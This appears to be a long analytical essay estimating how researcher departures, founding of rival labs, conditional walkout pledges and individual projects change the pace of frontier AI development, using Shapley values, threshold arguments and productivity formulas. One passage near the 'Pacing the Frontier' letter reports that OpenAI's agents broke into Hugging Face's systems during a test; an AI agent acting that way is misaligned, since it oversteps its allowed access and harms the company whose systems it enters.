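The best-known study of departures in AI, Gofman and Jin's *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* (2024), examined AI professors who left North American universities for companies between 2004 and 2018, and the AI companies that students from those universities later founded. After professors left, students founded fewer AI companies and raised less money for them. The effect was clearest when the professor had tenure, came from a top university or specialised in deep learning.

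These professors chose to leave, so the study cannot rely on chance as the studies of sudden deaths do. A university in decline might lose both its professors and its most ambitious students. Gofman and Jin tested for such local causes and thought they were unlikely to explain the results. They concluded that students had learned less about AI. That fits Waldinger's finding that students suffer when they lose good professors, even if established colleagues do not.

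However, new companies are a poor measure of the pace of AI development, and the study did not try to assess what the professors achieved in industry. A deep-learning professor who moved to Google in 2013 gained far more computing power than her university could offer. Her work there could improve the best systems immediately, while any harm to AI progress from her students losing her would appear years later. Such moves could easily have sped up AI progress overall.

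### Departures from frontier developers

Nobody has done a comparable study of the companies that now lead the field, but several of them have lost senior researchers in quick succession. The most important case began in late 2020, when Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, resigned. He and former colleagues founded Anthropic in 2021. Few departing groups have known more about the most important research direction of the time. Five of the ten researchers who wrote OpenAI's 2020 study of how language models improve with scale went to Anthropic, including Tom Brown, who was also first author on the GPT-3 paper.

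OpenAI's releases slowed after the team left, but the departures aren't needed to explain the slowdown. OpenAI announced GPT-3 fifteen months after GPT-2, then took almost three years to release GPT-4, in March 2023. Outside estimates suggest that GPT-4 took roughly 67 times as much training compute as GPT-3, and at the usual growth of 4.5 times a year, an increase that large takes about 2.8 years. OpenAI also tested the finished model for about seven months before releasing it. Perhaps OpenAI would have kept increasing its training compute faster than the trend if the team had stayed, but its release dates don't show whether it would have.

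OpenAI kept its lead after several of its researchers left to found Anthropic. It launched ChatGPT less than two years after Anthropic's founding, and GPT-4 ranked first in most comparisons for about a year after its release.

A second wave of departures came in 2024. Between May and September, OpenAI lost its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever; its chief technology officer, Mira Murati; its chief research officer, Bob McGrew; and John Schulman, a co-founder who had led much of the training behind ChatGPT and who joined Anthropic. Alec Radford, who had led the first GPT models, left in December. OpenAI's releases did not visibly slow. In the same months, it previewed o1, its first reasoning model, and announced o3, a much stronger successor.

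But the work on reasoning had started well before these people left, and some of them had contributed to it. In biology, the effect of a death took three or four years to become clear. AI research moves faster, but any harm from the 2024 departures would still have appeared in projects that began afterward, not in models that were nearly finished.

The same problem arises with Meta's hiring in the summer of 2025, when it recruited more than ten researchers from OpenAI, and others from Google and Anthropic, for a new laboratory. OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, weeks after most of the OpenAI researchers had left. It also recruited engineers from Meta and other companies that summer, and at least two researchers who had gone to Meta returned within weeks. OpenAI's staff had therefore changed again before anyone could measure the effect of losing a particular group.

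The industry as a whole shows no obvious slowdown either. Claude Opus 4.8, from 2026, scores 16 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and that gain came after most of these departures. But both models are from Anthropic, which was gaining researchers during this period.

### Why so few cases cannot settle it

An effect of plausible size would be too small to detect in any of these records. At 17 index points a year, one point is about three weeks of progress. A research lead with good judgement and control of a tenth of a company's experimental compute might add about 1.3 per cent to the company's research effort. Even if the whole field advanced only as fast as that company, losing her for a year would delay the best systems by about two days, or 0.09 points. Release dates ordinarily shift by much more than that.

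The studies of deaths needed many cases because a small effect is hard to detect in a few. With 112 deaths, Azoulay and colleagues could estimate the fall in co-authors' output with a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points. With only five such deaths, the standard error would have been nearly 12 points. The same average fall would then have been compatible with anything from a loss of 27 per cent to a gain of 16 per cent, too wide a range to show whether losing a star made any difference.

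Developers are also hard to match because there are only a few at the frontier and they hire from each other. If a researcher's move from OpenAI to Anthropic slows OpenAI by a week and speeds up Anthropic by a week, comparing the two companies would show a difference of two weeks, even though the effect on the whole field could be zero.

Li and colleagues came closer to a matched comparison in their study of job moves from 2010 to 2022. They found firms whose position in the network of AI hiring improved sharply later rose in value relative to firms that had been on similar paths. But a firm's value doesn't measure the pace of its research, and a company that suddenly attracts AI staff has often changed its strategy or raised money at the same time.

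Enforced breaks between jobs might provide better evidence. In 2025, the press reported that some British staff of Google DeepMind had contracts barring them from working for a competitor for up to a year after leaving, sometimes on full pay. California, where most American developers are based, does not enforce such bans. If the length of the break varied for reasons unrelated to a researcher's work, one could compare teams waiting for a new colleague with similar teams whose recruit started immediately. Developers would have to share their internal records, since public releases are too infrequent for this comparison.

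### When a leaver founds a rival

Death ends a scientist's research, but most people who leave an AI developer keep working on AI. After leaving OpenAI, Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence and Murati founded Thinking Machines Lab, so the field lost only the time they needed to start again. Leaving can speed up AI development if the new company also brings in money and people that would otherwise have gone elsewhere.

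Suppose ten researchers, each ten times as productive as the average, leave a developer and spend six months away from research to start a company. If an average researcher contributes 17.5 minutes of algorithmic progress a year, the field suffers a one-time loss of about 15 hours of progress. The new company then hires 500 researchers. If 100 of them come from other fields and the rest would have worked on AI anyway, those 100 add about 29 hours of progress every year. This gain outweighs the loss before the company's first full year of research is over, so the founders' departure speeds up the field overall.

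The number of additional researchers matters most in this example. If all 500 came from other AI companies and were not replaced, the new company would add nobody to the field. Likewise, its money and chips speed up the field only if other AI companies would not have had them otherwise.

Anthropic probably did increase the total effort going into AI. By September 2026 it had 5,300 employees and had become one of the leading developers, and it is unlikely that all of those people, and all the money spent on its chips, would have gone into AI without it. It also gave OpenAI a competitor with similar skills. Anthropic had a working version of its chatbot, Claude, in 2022 but held it back, partly out of concern about speeding up a race. It released Claude in March 2023, after ChatGPT had started one.

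In 1957 eight employees left physicist William Shockley's semiconductor company. They disliked his management and disagreed with him about which devices to develop. They founded Fairchild Semiconductor, which developed a practical way to manufacture integrated circuits, and two of them later founded Intel. Shockley's company never had a commercial success. His employees would probably have achieved far less if they had stayed, so their departure very likely sped up progress in electronics. The effect may have been small, since Jack Kilby at Texas Instruments independently built an integrated circuit in 1958.

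Researchers who leave can also pursue ideas that their employer neglected. Yann LeCun announced in November 2025 that he would leave Meta to found a company based on models of the physical world, because he thinks language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. His departure could speed up work on an approach that few others are pursuing, if he is right and Meta would not have given him enough chips to prove it. If he is wrong, it may mainly divert money and talent from methods that work.

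Once a new developer exists, it becomes a little easier for others to follow. In Li and colleagues' American data, a company that had attracted twice as many AI workers in the past later attracted about 2.06 times as many new ones. For other workers the figure was about 1.95. The difference is small, and companies that attract people one year may simply be good places to work the next. People also often move from new developers to established ones. In January 2026, for example, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, two co-founders of Thinking Machines Lab, returned to OpenAI.

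A researcher who leaves because she wants AI to progress more slowly has to consider what she will do next. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and did not join a competitor. A younger researcher with the same worries could raise a billion dollars to build AI more carefully, and might speed up AI progress more than if she had kept her old job.

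## When researchers act together: thresholds, pledges and shared credit

When ten researchers leave the same developer in one week, their combined effect on the pace of AI development can be much larger or much smaller than the sum of the effects they would have had if each had left alone.

Suppose a new training method would let a developer release its next model two months earlier, and either of two engineers, Ana and Ben, could build it. If Ana leaves, Ben builds it just as fast, so her counterfactual effect is zero, and so is his. But if both leave, the release is delayed by two months. Now suppose the method requires both of them, because Ana knows the mathematics and Ben knows the chips. If either one leaves, the release is delayed by the full two months. Their separate effects then add up to four months, even though losing both would delay the release by only two.

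Researchers in a large field partly cover for each other, as Ana and Ben do when either could build the method. With 10,000 researchers and a labour elasticity of one third, each average researcher adds one part in 30,000 to the pace of algorithmic progress. Multiplying that by 5,000 gives 17 per cent, but the pace would fall by 21 per cent if 5,000 researchers left at once, because each departure makes the remaining researchers matter more.

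### The Shapley value

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley, a mathematician who later won the Nobel prize in economics, proposed a way to divide a joint result among the people who produced it. Imagine that they join the project one at a time, and note how much each person adds on arrival. Her Shapley value is the average of what she adds over every possible order of arrival. For *n* people, the value of person *i* is

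φ_*i* = Σ_*S* [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

Here *S* is any group without person *i*, |*S*| is its size, and *v*(*S*) is what that group would achieve alone. The fraction in front is the share of all arrival orders in which exactly the members of *S* come before person *i*.

With two people there are only two orders to average.

| | If Ana joins first | If Ben joins first | Shapley value of each | Counterfactual effect of each |
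|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either could build the method | Ana adds 2 months, Ben 0 | Ben adds 2 months, Ana 0 | 1 month | 0 |
| The method takes both | Ana adds 0, Ben 2 months | Ben adds 0, Ana 2 months | 1 month | 2 months |

Shapley values always add up to the group's total. People who contribute equally get equal values, and someone who never adds anything gets zero. If we also require that a person's value for two unrelated projects taken together equal the sum of their values for each, the Shapley value is the only formula that meets all four conditions.

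Nuño Sempere argued in *Shapley values* (2019) that people who want to do good should maximise their Shapley value instead of their counterfactual effect. In one of his examples, each of twenty people can either join a project worth 100 that needs all of them or complete a project worth 10 alone. Someone who expects the other nineteen to join counts the whole 100 as her counterfactual effect. If everyone reasons this way, all twenty join and produce 100 instead of the 200 they could have produced separately. The joint project gives each person a Shapley value of only 5, so people who maximise that value choose the separate projects.

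Sempere also imagines ten people who each reproduce and release the language model GPT-2, where the first release does all the damage. No single person makes a difference, because the other nine would have released it anyway. The Shapley value assigns each person a tenth of the damage.

### Dividing credit and making decisions

One reply to Sempere objected that the Shapley value gives bad advice once other people have committed. If nineteen of the twenty have started the joint project and cannot turn back, the last person adds 100 by joining and 10 by working alone. Her equal share of the joint project is only 5, so comparing that share with 10 would lead her to work alone, even though joining adds more. *Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, by the philosopher Derek Parfit, makes the same point with rescue missions, one of which appears in Philosophy Now. Four people can save a hundred lives,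 but only if all four take part, and one of them could save fifty lives alone somewhere else. Her equal share of the joint rescue is only 25 lives, but if she goes elsewhere, fifty fewer people survive.

A defender of the Shapley value answered that this misapplies it, because commitments that nobody can reverse should be treated as fixed. When only one person still has a decision to make, her Shapley value equals her counterfactual effect. Both sides could accept this version, but they still disagreed about how often other people's choices are fixed. One participant argued that large donors make similar decisions year after year, and that other donors adjust to their habits. AI developers are in a similar position, since each plans its hiring and spending around what it expects its rivals to do. A researcher with a single job offer is usually in a different position, because few people will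 change their plans based on her answer.

The Shapley value also depends on how we count the participants. Sempere divides the credit for a vaccination campaign between a government and a charity that sends out reminders. The charity is credited with 250,000 vaccinations if the government counts as one participant, but only about 45,000 if it counts as ten agencies. If a researcher and her company are both indispensable to a discovery, her Shapley value is half the discovery's value. It falls to a fifth if we also count an investor, a chip maker and a cloud provider as indispensable, even though counting them doesn't change when the discovery happens.

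Hiring shows most clearly why the Shapley value cannot replace the counterfactual effect. Suppose a company has one post and six equally good applicants with no other work. The company's Shapley value is 86 per cent of what the post produces, and each applicant's is 2.4 per cent. The five rejected applicants get the same 2.4 per cent as the one hired, so an applicant cannot learn from her Shapley value what would change if she withdrew.

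A researcher who wants to know how her own choice affects the pace of AI development needs to estimate its counterfactual effect, given her best guess about what others will do. If she and her colleagues can still agree on a plan, they should estimate the counterfactual effect of the whole group. The Shapley value is useful afterwards, if they want to divide the credit or the blame.

### A small chance of being decisive

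Some group effects begin only at a threshold. A developer might cope with nineteen resignations from a team but postpone a training run by 40 days after the twentieth. A researcher who is thinking of leaving will probably make no difference, because the total will probably reach twenty without her or fall short even with her. But there is a small chance that exactly nineteen others leave and her resignation causes the whole delay.

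In *Correspondence*, Parfit (1981) defended counting such small chances. On one estimate, a single vote had a 1 in 100 million chance of deciding an American presidential election. The country had 200 million people, so the expected benefit of a vote for the better candidate was twice what the average American would gain if that candidate won. Voting was worthwhile if that average gain was more than half the burden of voting. Parfit allowed that it may be irrational to worry about a one-in-a-million risk of killing one person, but he thought a nuclear engineer should certainly worry about the same risk of killing a million.

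Kagan (2011) turned this into a general answer to the claim that one person's act makes no difference. His example is a butcher who orders another crate of 25 chickens whenever he has sold 25. Most purchases change nothing, but one in 25 causes an order for 25 more birds. A customer who doesn't know how many have been sold therefore adds, on average, one chicken to the butcher's orders. Crate size doesn't change this average, because a larger crate lowers the chance of triggering an order and raises the size of the order by the same factor.

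Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, replied that people often know enough to put the chance much lower. He imagines a man who prints 20,000 T-shirts a month, always sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and would print 25,000 next month only if he sold more than 18,000. Crossing that threshold would add 5,000 shirts, but the chance that one customer buys exactly the 18,001st shirt is far below 1 in 5,000, so on average her purchase adds almost nothing to production. Budolfson argues that supply chains for meat and electricity contain similar slack. The reliability of the slack matters most, because even a small buffer makes a decisive purchase very unlikely if everyone can count on it.

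If a team's twentieth resignation would delay a training run by 40 days, the expected effect of one researcher's resignation depends on how many colleagues she expects to leave. If resignations are independent and average five a quarter, the chance that exactly nineteen others leave is about one in a million, and her expected effect is about four seconds of delay. If the team is in revolt and she expects about twenty others to leave, the chance is 9 per cent and her expected effect is three and a half days. Dividing the 40 days equally among twenty people gives two days each, which is far too high in the quiet quarter and too low in the revolt. Real resignations cluster because colleagues share grievances and follow each other out, so even in a quarter that begins quietly, the chance is well above one in a million.

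If many acts together have a large effect, slack cannot make every one of them ineffective. *Counting Your Chickens* (Isaacs, Lerner and Russell, 2022) starts from an estimate that farmers would raise about 760,000 more chickens if Americans bought a million more. The separate effects of those million purchases, added one after another, must come to 760,000, so they average 0.76 of a chicken. A buyer with no reason to think her purchase less effective than the rest should expect it to have roughly that effect. A shop worker who knows the store's ordering rules may have such a reason.

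An AI researcher can argue the same way from the labour elasticity. If large changes in the number of researchers change the pace, her departure probably has close to the average effect, unless she knows of a buffer at her company, such as a long list of qualified applicants.

Such a buffer may also protect the company against a small group. Richard Yetter Chappell argues that the best reasons for thinking one person's sacrifice pointless apply equally to people acting together (*When is inefficacy objectionable*, Philosophy, et cetera, 2020). If a developer can absorb nineteen resignations, ten people who resign together achieve no more than one person who resigns alone.

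Parfit had argued that people should sometimes judge an act by what they and others together bring about, even if the act alone changes nothing. In a rough draft, *What We Together Do* (Parfit, 1988), he called that a mistake and said we never need to appeal to those joint effects. On his later view, the fact that Ana and Ben could delay the model together gives Ana no reason to leave if Ben will stay whatever she does, but it does give her a reason if her leaving might persuade him.

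### How many would have to quit to halve the pace

In 2026, Terence Coelho asked on LessWrong roughly how many technical researchers would have to quit to halve the pace of frontier AI progress over the next year. He clarified that the researchers would be chosen as well as possible, with full knowledge of everyone's record, and that companies could hire replacements immediately.

In one reply, a commenter who claimed no relevant expertise estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had about 25,000 staff, allowing for rapid hiring, and treated them all as researchers. If the top 1 to 10 per cent contribute far more than the rest, the departure of about 100 people might be enough. The commenter's first range was 25 to 1,000. They then raised the lower end to 100, partly because they had read that some 50 senior people had left OpenAI, and partly because their first guess had not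 properly allowed for there being several companies. They thought those departures could plausibly have halved OpenAI's pace, but its releases did not visibly slow.

Coelho also asked about a field of 10,000 researchers in which 20 per cent produce 80 per cent of the results. If the algorithmic pace is proportional to labour and nobody replaces those who leave, the pace halves once the researchers who produce half the output are gone. Under the Pareto formula, the top fraction *p* of researchers produce a share *p*^0.139 of the output. Solving *p*^0.139 = 0.5 gives *p* = 0.0067, or the top 67 researchers.

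With a labour elasticity of one third, the algorithmic pace varies with the cube root of labour. To halve the pace, labour must fall to an eighth of its former level, so the people who leave must have produced seven eighths of the output. If the most productive researchers leave first, the share *p* who must leave satisfies *p*^0.139 = 0.875, which gives 0.38, or about 3,800 people. The top 100 produce 53 per cent of the output, and losing them slows the pace by about 22 per cent.

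Both answers rise steeply if researchers are more equal. An *a* of 1.5 in the Pareto formula is close to the figure for scientific citations.

| Inequality | Needed to halve the pace if it is proportional to labour | Needed if the elasticity is one third | Slowdown if the top 100 leave (elasticity one third) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80/20 (*a* = 1.16) | 67 | 3,800 | 22% |
| *a* = 1.5 | 1,250 | 6,700 | 8% |
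| *a* = 2 | 2,500 | 7,700 | 3% |

The column for an elasticity of one third takes a formula for small changes to the present mix of people and chips and applies it to a loss of seven eighths of research labour. Nobody has observed a frontier developer lose that much labour while keeping all its chips. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates of how easily compute replaces people lead to opposite answers for so large a loss. If people and experiments work in fixed proportions and are now in balance, the answer is 67 again. If σ is 2.58, the algorithmic pace never halves, even if all 10,000 leave, because in the formula chips can do slightly more than half of the research with no people at all. This absurd result shows that none of these formulas is much use for predicting the effect of a mass resignation.

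Coelho's rule that companies can hire replacements makes little difference in the extreme case. If the top 67 researchers leave and the company replaces them with 67 people as good as the average of those who remain, the newcomers restore only about a third of 1 per cent of the original output. But if much of the output of those who left came from their large compute budgets, colleagues who inherit those budgets would restore much more, and 67 departures would not be enough.

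The calculation also covers only algorithms. If training compute keeps growing as before, a 22 per cent slowdown in algorithmic progress slows overall AI progress by about 9 per cent, which makes the best systems 34 days late after a year. A real walkout could cause a longer delay, because large training runs need skilled people and investors might stop paying for chips. The delay might also be shorter in the first year, when companies could still release models that were nearly finished.

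### A pledge that takes effect only if others sign

A researcher who would stop if hundreds of others did may see no point in stopping alone. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal published in May 2026, tries to solve this with a conditional promise. Each signer would agree to stop work on advancing AI models for at least *K* months if at least *N* employees at each frontier developer signed too. The proposal leaves both numbers open. Signers could take a holiday or unpaid leave, walk out against company policy, or come to work and do only safety research.

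The plan begins with a survey to find out whether employees would accept any version of the pledge. If enough would, a website would collect signatures under real names and verify where each signer works. It would keep the names secret until the condition was met, but publish a running count for each company under a label such as "Org. A", so that signers could see when the condition was close to being met and prepare. The proposed companies are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

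Signing carries little risk unless enough others sign, so nobody sacrifices a career for nothing. But requiring *N* signatures at every company makes the condition very hard to meet. If each of the seven companies had a 50 per cent chance of reaching *N*, independently of the others, all seven would reach it less than 1 per cent of the time. If each had an 80 per cent chance, all seven would reach it 21 per cent of the time. Once a company has *N* signatures, more signatures there don't make the walkout more likely, so employees at the company with the fewest signers have the most influence.

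If the condition were met, the direct slowdown could be small. Suppose 100 people at each of the seven companies stopped work for six months. If these 700 were average members of a field of 10,000, and the labour elasticity is one third, the best systems would arrive about two days late. If they were the 700 most productive people in a field with 80/20 inequality, the delay would be about 25 days, though the formula is again less reliable in this case. Companies would probably not replace people who planned to return, so ignoring replacement is more reasonable here than after a resignation.

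According to the proposal, much of the benefit would come from publicity. Many signatures would show that researchers are willing to make sacrifices to slow down, which is stronger evidence of concern than an open letter. A walkout would also give governments time to act and more reason to do so. Even failure might help, on this view, because researchers' reluctance to act would weaken the argument that the industry can regulate itself. But politicians could just as easily take a low count as a sign that researchers are not very worried.

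The practical obstacles are serious. The organisers would have to verify employment without alerting employers, and the proposal concludes there is probably no risk-free way to authenticate a work email address. Signers could lose their jobs, and some foreign employees in the United States would then have 60 days to find another visa sponsor. Researchers in China might face closer government attention. The survey would probably need ethics board approval, and therefore a partner such as a university. Signers would also need a way to withdraw if they changed jobs.

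A commenter raised the more basic problem that a walkout by researchers may barely slow AI progress if that progress depends mostly on model size and data quality. The commenter also estimated that the less trustworthy developers were two to five months behind the leaders, so a year-long pause would have to include them, especially xAI. The proposal's author replied that most people think companies still need their researchers, but agreed that researchers may not have this much influence for much longer. If AI agents take over more of the research, a walkout in 2028 would withdraw a smaller share of the labour than one in 2026.

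Nobody has published a count of how many employees would sign a pledge. After one researcher resigned, Interconnects' *One resignation turned the embers* judged that a substantial group at the frontier developers shared his views, though perhaps not a majority. Fewer would probably sign, because giving up six months' pay is much harder than sharing a colleague's worries.

### What scientists and AI staff have changed by acting together

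Scientists have paused their own work before. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg called for a voluntary halt to certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The halt lasted about seven months, until about 140 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and replaced it with safety rules that, Grace notes, banned some experiments outright. The US National Institutes of Health issued its own guidelines in 1976 and could withhold grants from anyone who ignored them. The rules affected laboratories for years, but the delay to useful products was probably modest, since a young company, Genentech, and its collaborators were producing human insulin in bacteria by 1978.

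Grace also describes how Leo Szilárd and other physicists kept nuclear research from helping Germany in the 1940s. A journal could check a result and record who found it first, then publish the details later. This limited who could use the research without changing how much was done. It also removed much of the reason to publish anyway, because a physicist who kept quiet did not lose credit to one who published.

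The 2026 pledge was partly inspired by biologists who decided not to create mirror life, organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in all known living things. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria might escape the defences of people, animals and plants. Some of them had given up their own goal of creating such organisms. They gave up much less than AI researchers would, because mirror bacteria were probably at least a decade away and no company was selling them. Very few laboratories could have attempted the work, so a small number of people could stop most of it.

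Employees of one company can change its decisions more easily than the pace of a technology. In 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew its contract. The Pentagon continued the programme with other contractors, including Palantir, so the protest probably delayed the technology by no more than the time those contractors needed to take over. Google also promised not to develop AI for weapons, but dropped that promise in 2025.

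The clearest success of collective action by AI staff probably kept development going. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Altman was back within five days. The threat was credible enough that almost nobody had to stop work. Microsoft's offer removed most of the risk for signers, and many of them had a financial interest in OpenAI's survival. The signatures together reversed the board's decision, but there were so many that no single one made a difference. Someone among the first hundred signers may have had a larger effect by encouraging others to sign.

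The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026 asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. It did not call for a pause or threaten to withdraw any labour. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the number of signatories at about 1,337, including senior people from all the major Western developers. According to Zvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Dean Ball, a policy writer who signed the letter, said he had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's. Such a policy would make AI arrive later than it otherwise would, even though each year's progress would be larger than the last.

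Senator Bernie Sanders soon cited the scientists' letter in support of a stronger demand. He wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta calling on them to pause development, and threatened action in the Senate if they refused. OpenAI did slow some of its work that summer, but its agents had just broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during a test. That incident alone is enough to explain the slowdown, so we cannot credit the letter.

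One person's decision may also influence colleagues directly. According to Zvi, the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving argued that nobody should be doing capabilities research at a frontier developer at that point, and that each person or company that stops makes it easier for others to follow. If each resignation led to an average of 0.5 more, the first would eventually result in two resignations, including itself. With an average of 0.1 more, the total would be only about 1.1. Nobody has measured this average for AI companies, and it would be hard to tell whether people were following a colleague or reacting to the same bad news.

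Even an unlikely change in policy can outweigh the loss of labour. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the letter made a rule delaying the best systems by six months one percentage point more likely. The expected delay would be 1.8 days, or about two minutes for each signer. An average researcher in a field of 10,000 would have to stop work for more than three months to cause a two-minute delay, even if nobody replaced her. But two minutes is an average, and the 1,337th signature probably added much less than the first few from chief scientists.

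## From parts to a number: estimates for one person and for one project

Hardly anyone has published a figure for how much one person or one project changes the pace of AI development. The few published estimates use different units and assumptions, so comparing them requires some conversion.

### A 400-hour side project

An observer of an online discussion about an engineer's plan to automate part of coding estimated how much harm a typical small machine-learning project does by speeding up AI. The estimate assumed 400 hours of work, or 0.2 years for one full-time person. It took for granted that such work brings advanced AI forward and that an earlier arrival raises the risk of human extinction. On these assumptions, the project would shorten the lives of people now alive by about 17 years in total, or roughly 370 hours for every hour worked.

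The total of 17 years sounds large because it adds up the losses of 8.2 billion people, about 0.065 seconds each. Converting that into a change of pace requires an estimate of the chance that advanced AI kills everyone. If the chance is 10 per cent, and people lose time only because the catastrophe comes sooner, the project brings advanced AI forward by about 0.65 seconds. If an earlier arrival also makes the catastrophe more likely, the same loss implies a smaller change of date.

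By the headcount measure, an average researcher who works for 0.2 years in a field of 10,000 makes the best systems arrive about a minute and a half sooner, over a hundred times the other estimate. Both figures may be reasonable, because a typical small project is far removed from a frontier developer's work.

Readers' most useful objection to the estimate was also based on that distance. If most progress at the frontier comes from the main AI companies, an average over all projects is a poor guide to any particular one. A side project might slow the frontier slightly by occupying someone who would otherwise have worked there, or speed it up by drawing more people into AI. For a coding tool, a better question is whether researchers at the leading companies would use it and get more done. The person who made the estimate accepted the point, and added that the side project could count as a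 slowdown if the engineer would otherwise have taken a job at a leading developer, but not if they would have taken up a different hobby.

Other readers complained that the estimate left out the project's benefits, and that the same reasoning would count against every improvement in computing since engineers first used computers to design computers. The benefits matter when deciding whether to do the project, but they don't change its effect on the pace of AI development. The second complaint is partly about pace, because an argument that applies equally to every improvement can't be used to tell which ones have a noticeable effect.

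### Seven hundred experiments in two days

A project with a measured result is easier to assess. Fortune (2026) reports that Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, let an AI agent run experiments on a small language model for two days. The agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that shortened training. When Karpathy applied the same changes to a larger but still fairly small model, it trained about 11 per cent faster.

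An 11 per cent rise in efficiency would put the leading developers' algorithms about 35 days ahead and the best systems about two weeks ahead if the developers could use the whole gain, which they probably can't. METR (2026) warns that agents may do well on textbook or toy problems without being able to improve the highly optimised algorithms used at the frontier. If a tenth of the gain carries over, and the developers would otherwise have found the same changes within a month, the best systems would be about a day and a half ahead for that month and no longer ahead after it. If the developers already used all 20 changes, the effect is zero.

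The lead is probably short, because an agent that finds 20 improvements in two days can find them for other people too. Karpathy's way of working may therefore have mattered more than his results. Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, soon tried the same method on his own model and reported a 19 per cent gain in performance after 37 experiments overnight. But Lütke, like Karpathy, was reporting on his own project, and the gain was for a model trained on one company's data.

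### Two formulas for the same work

For a person, the earlier estimates of productivity, replacement and lead time fit into two short formulas. By the headcount measure,

effect of a year's work = *b* × *q* × (1 − *r*)

where *b* is the average researcher's effect (17.5 minutes of algorithmic progress in a field of 10,000), *q* is the person's productivity relative to the average, and *r* is the fraction of her work that replacements would supply.

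By the direction measure,

expected effect of a year's work = *p* × *T* × *d*

where *p* is her chance of opening a new line of research that year, *T* is the lead time, and *d* is the share of algorithmic progress that depends on the new line. The product *T* × *d* is how far behind algorithms would be without her. With a one-year lead and a fifth of all progress, that is 73 days.

The direction formula omits *r* because the lead time, *T*, already accounts for what other people would have done. If her employer would have given the same question to her replacement, *T* is short, so subtracting the replacement's work as well would count it twice.

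Adding the two results would also count some work twice, because the headcount measure divides all algorithmic progress among researchers, including the progress that came from new directions. If a researcher's headcount effect is 15 hours and their direction effect is 17 hours, these are alternative estimates of the same contribution, and their sum of 32 hours would overstate it.

### Three researchers

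The table applies the formulas to an average engineer, an average member of the most productive 1 per cent, and a researcher with a 1 per cent chance each year of opening a new direction. The figures for the first two assume that nobody replaces them. The last row assumes that each year algorithmic efficiency triples and training compute grows 4.5-fold, both of which are rates estimated from data.

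| | Average engineer | Average member of the top 1% | 1% chance of a new direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Headcount | Headcount | Direction |
| Measured inputs | Labour's share of spending (one third) | Labour's share of spending (one third) | None |
| Assumed inputs | 10,000 researchers, no parallel penalty | The same, and 80/20 inequality | The 1% chance, a one-year lead, a fifth of progress |
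| Algorithmic progress from a year's work | 17.5 minutes | 15 hours | 0.7 days on average, 73 days if she succeeds |
| Best systems arrive earlier by | 7 minutes | 6.5 hours | 7 hours on average, 31 days if she succeeds |

Only one input to the estimates of the three effects on algorithms was measured, and only indirectly. The rest are guesses, some better informed than others.

For the engineer, replacement lowers the 17.5 minutes to between 12 and 15 on the assumptions used earlier.

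The estimate for the top researcher depends more on why she is productive. If her successor takes over her chips and team and reaches half her output, her effect falls from 15 hours to just under 8. It falls to an hour and a half if the successor reaches nine tenths.

Coelho found someone else's estimate for a random frontier researcher surprising, because its assumptions seemed to favour a large effect at every step. Coelho suggested amending it to use an 80/20 distribution, under which a typical member of the top 1 per cent is worth 53 average researchers.

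In a discussion of AI forecasts, participants used an estimate that a company would progress 2.5 times as fast if all its researchers were as good as its best ones. With a labour elasticity of one third, a 2.5-fold speed-up takes about 16 times the labour (2.5³). A top researcher would then be worth about 16 average ones, and a year of her work would bring AI progress forward by about 4.6 hours. If progress were proportional to labour, she would be worth only 2.5 average ones. The conversion treats one very good researcher as equivalent to many ordinary ones, which is doubtful when the work needs judgement more than hours.

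Judging roughly by the history of AI, the third researcher's 1 per cent chance is about 25 times the average. The Transformer, the scaling of language models and reasoning models all date from 2017 to 2024, so the field opened a major direction about every two and a half years. If ten people were essential each time, four people a year out of 10,000 do what she hopes to do, which makes the average chance 0.04 per cent.

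An average chance of 0.04 per cent gives an expected effect of 42 minutes a year. If any nine of the ten people could have managed without the tenth, each person's effect is close to zero. If we instead divide the credit equally, each person's effect is about 4 minutes. The headcount measure's 17.5 minutes lies between 4 and 42, so the two measures don't clearly disagree about average researchers. But both rest on so many guesses that this agreement is weak evidence for either.

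### Which guesses matter most

The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their central values. The headcount rows start from the average engineer's 17.5 minutes, and the direction rows start from the third researcher's 17.5 hours (0.73 days). The two numbers match by coincidence.

| Input and central value | Range | Algorithmic progress from a year's work | Highest result ÷ lowest |
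|---|---|---|---|
| **Headcount** | | | |
| Researchers in the field (10,000) | 25,000 to 2,000 | 7 to 88 minutes | 12.5 |
| Labour elasticity (one third) | 0.04 to 0.56 | 2 to 29 minutes | 14 |
| Share of her work that nobody replaces (all) | 18% to 100% | 3 to 17.5 minutes | 5.6 |
| Productivity relative to the average (1) | 0.47 to 53 | 8 minutes to 15 hours | 110 |
| **Direction** | | | |
| Yearly chance of a new direction (1%) | 0.04% to 5% | 42 minutes to 3.7 days | 125 |
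| Lead time (1 year) | 6 months to 3 years | 9 hours to 2.2 days | 6 |
| Share of progress that depends on it (a fifth) | 5% to 72% | 4 hours to 2.6 days | 14 |

The field could be as large as everyone employed at the three largest American developers or as small as the researchers at one secretive leading company. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* describes a hypothetical future frontier company with 4,000 researchers and engineers. If such a company led the field and learned nothing from others, an average member of its staff would add about 44 minutes.

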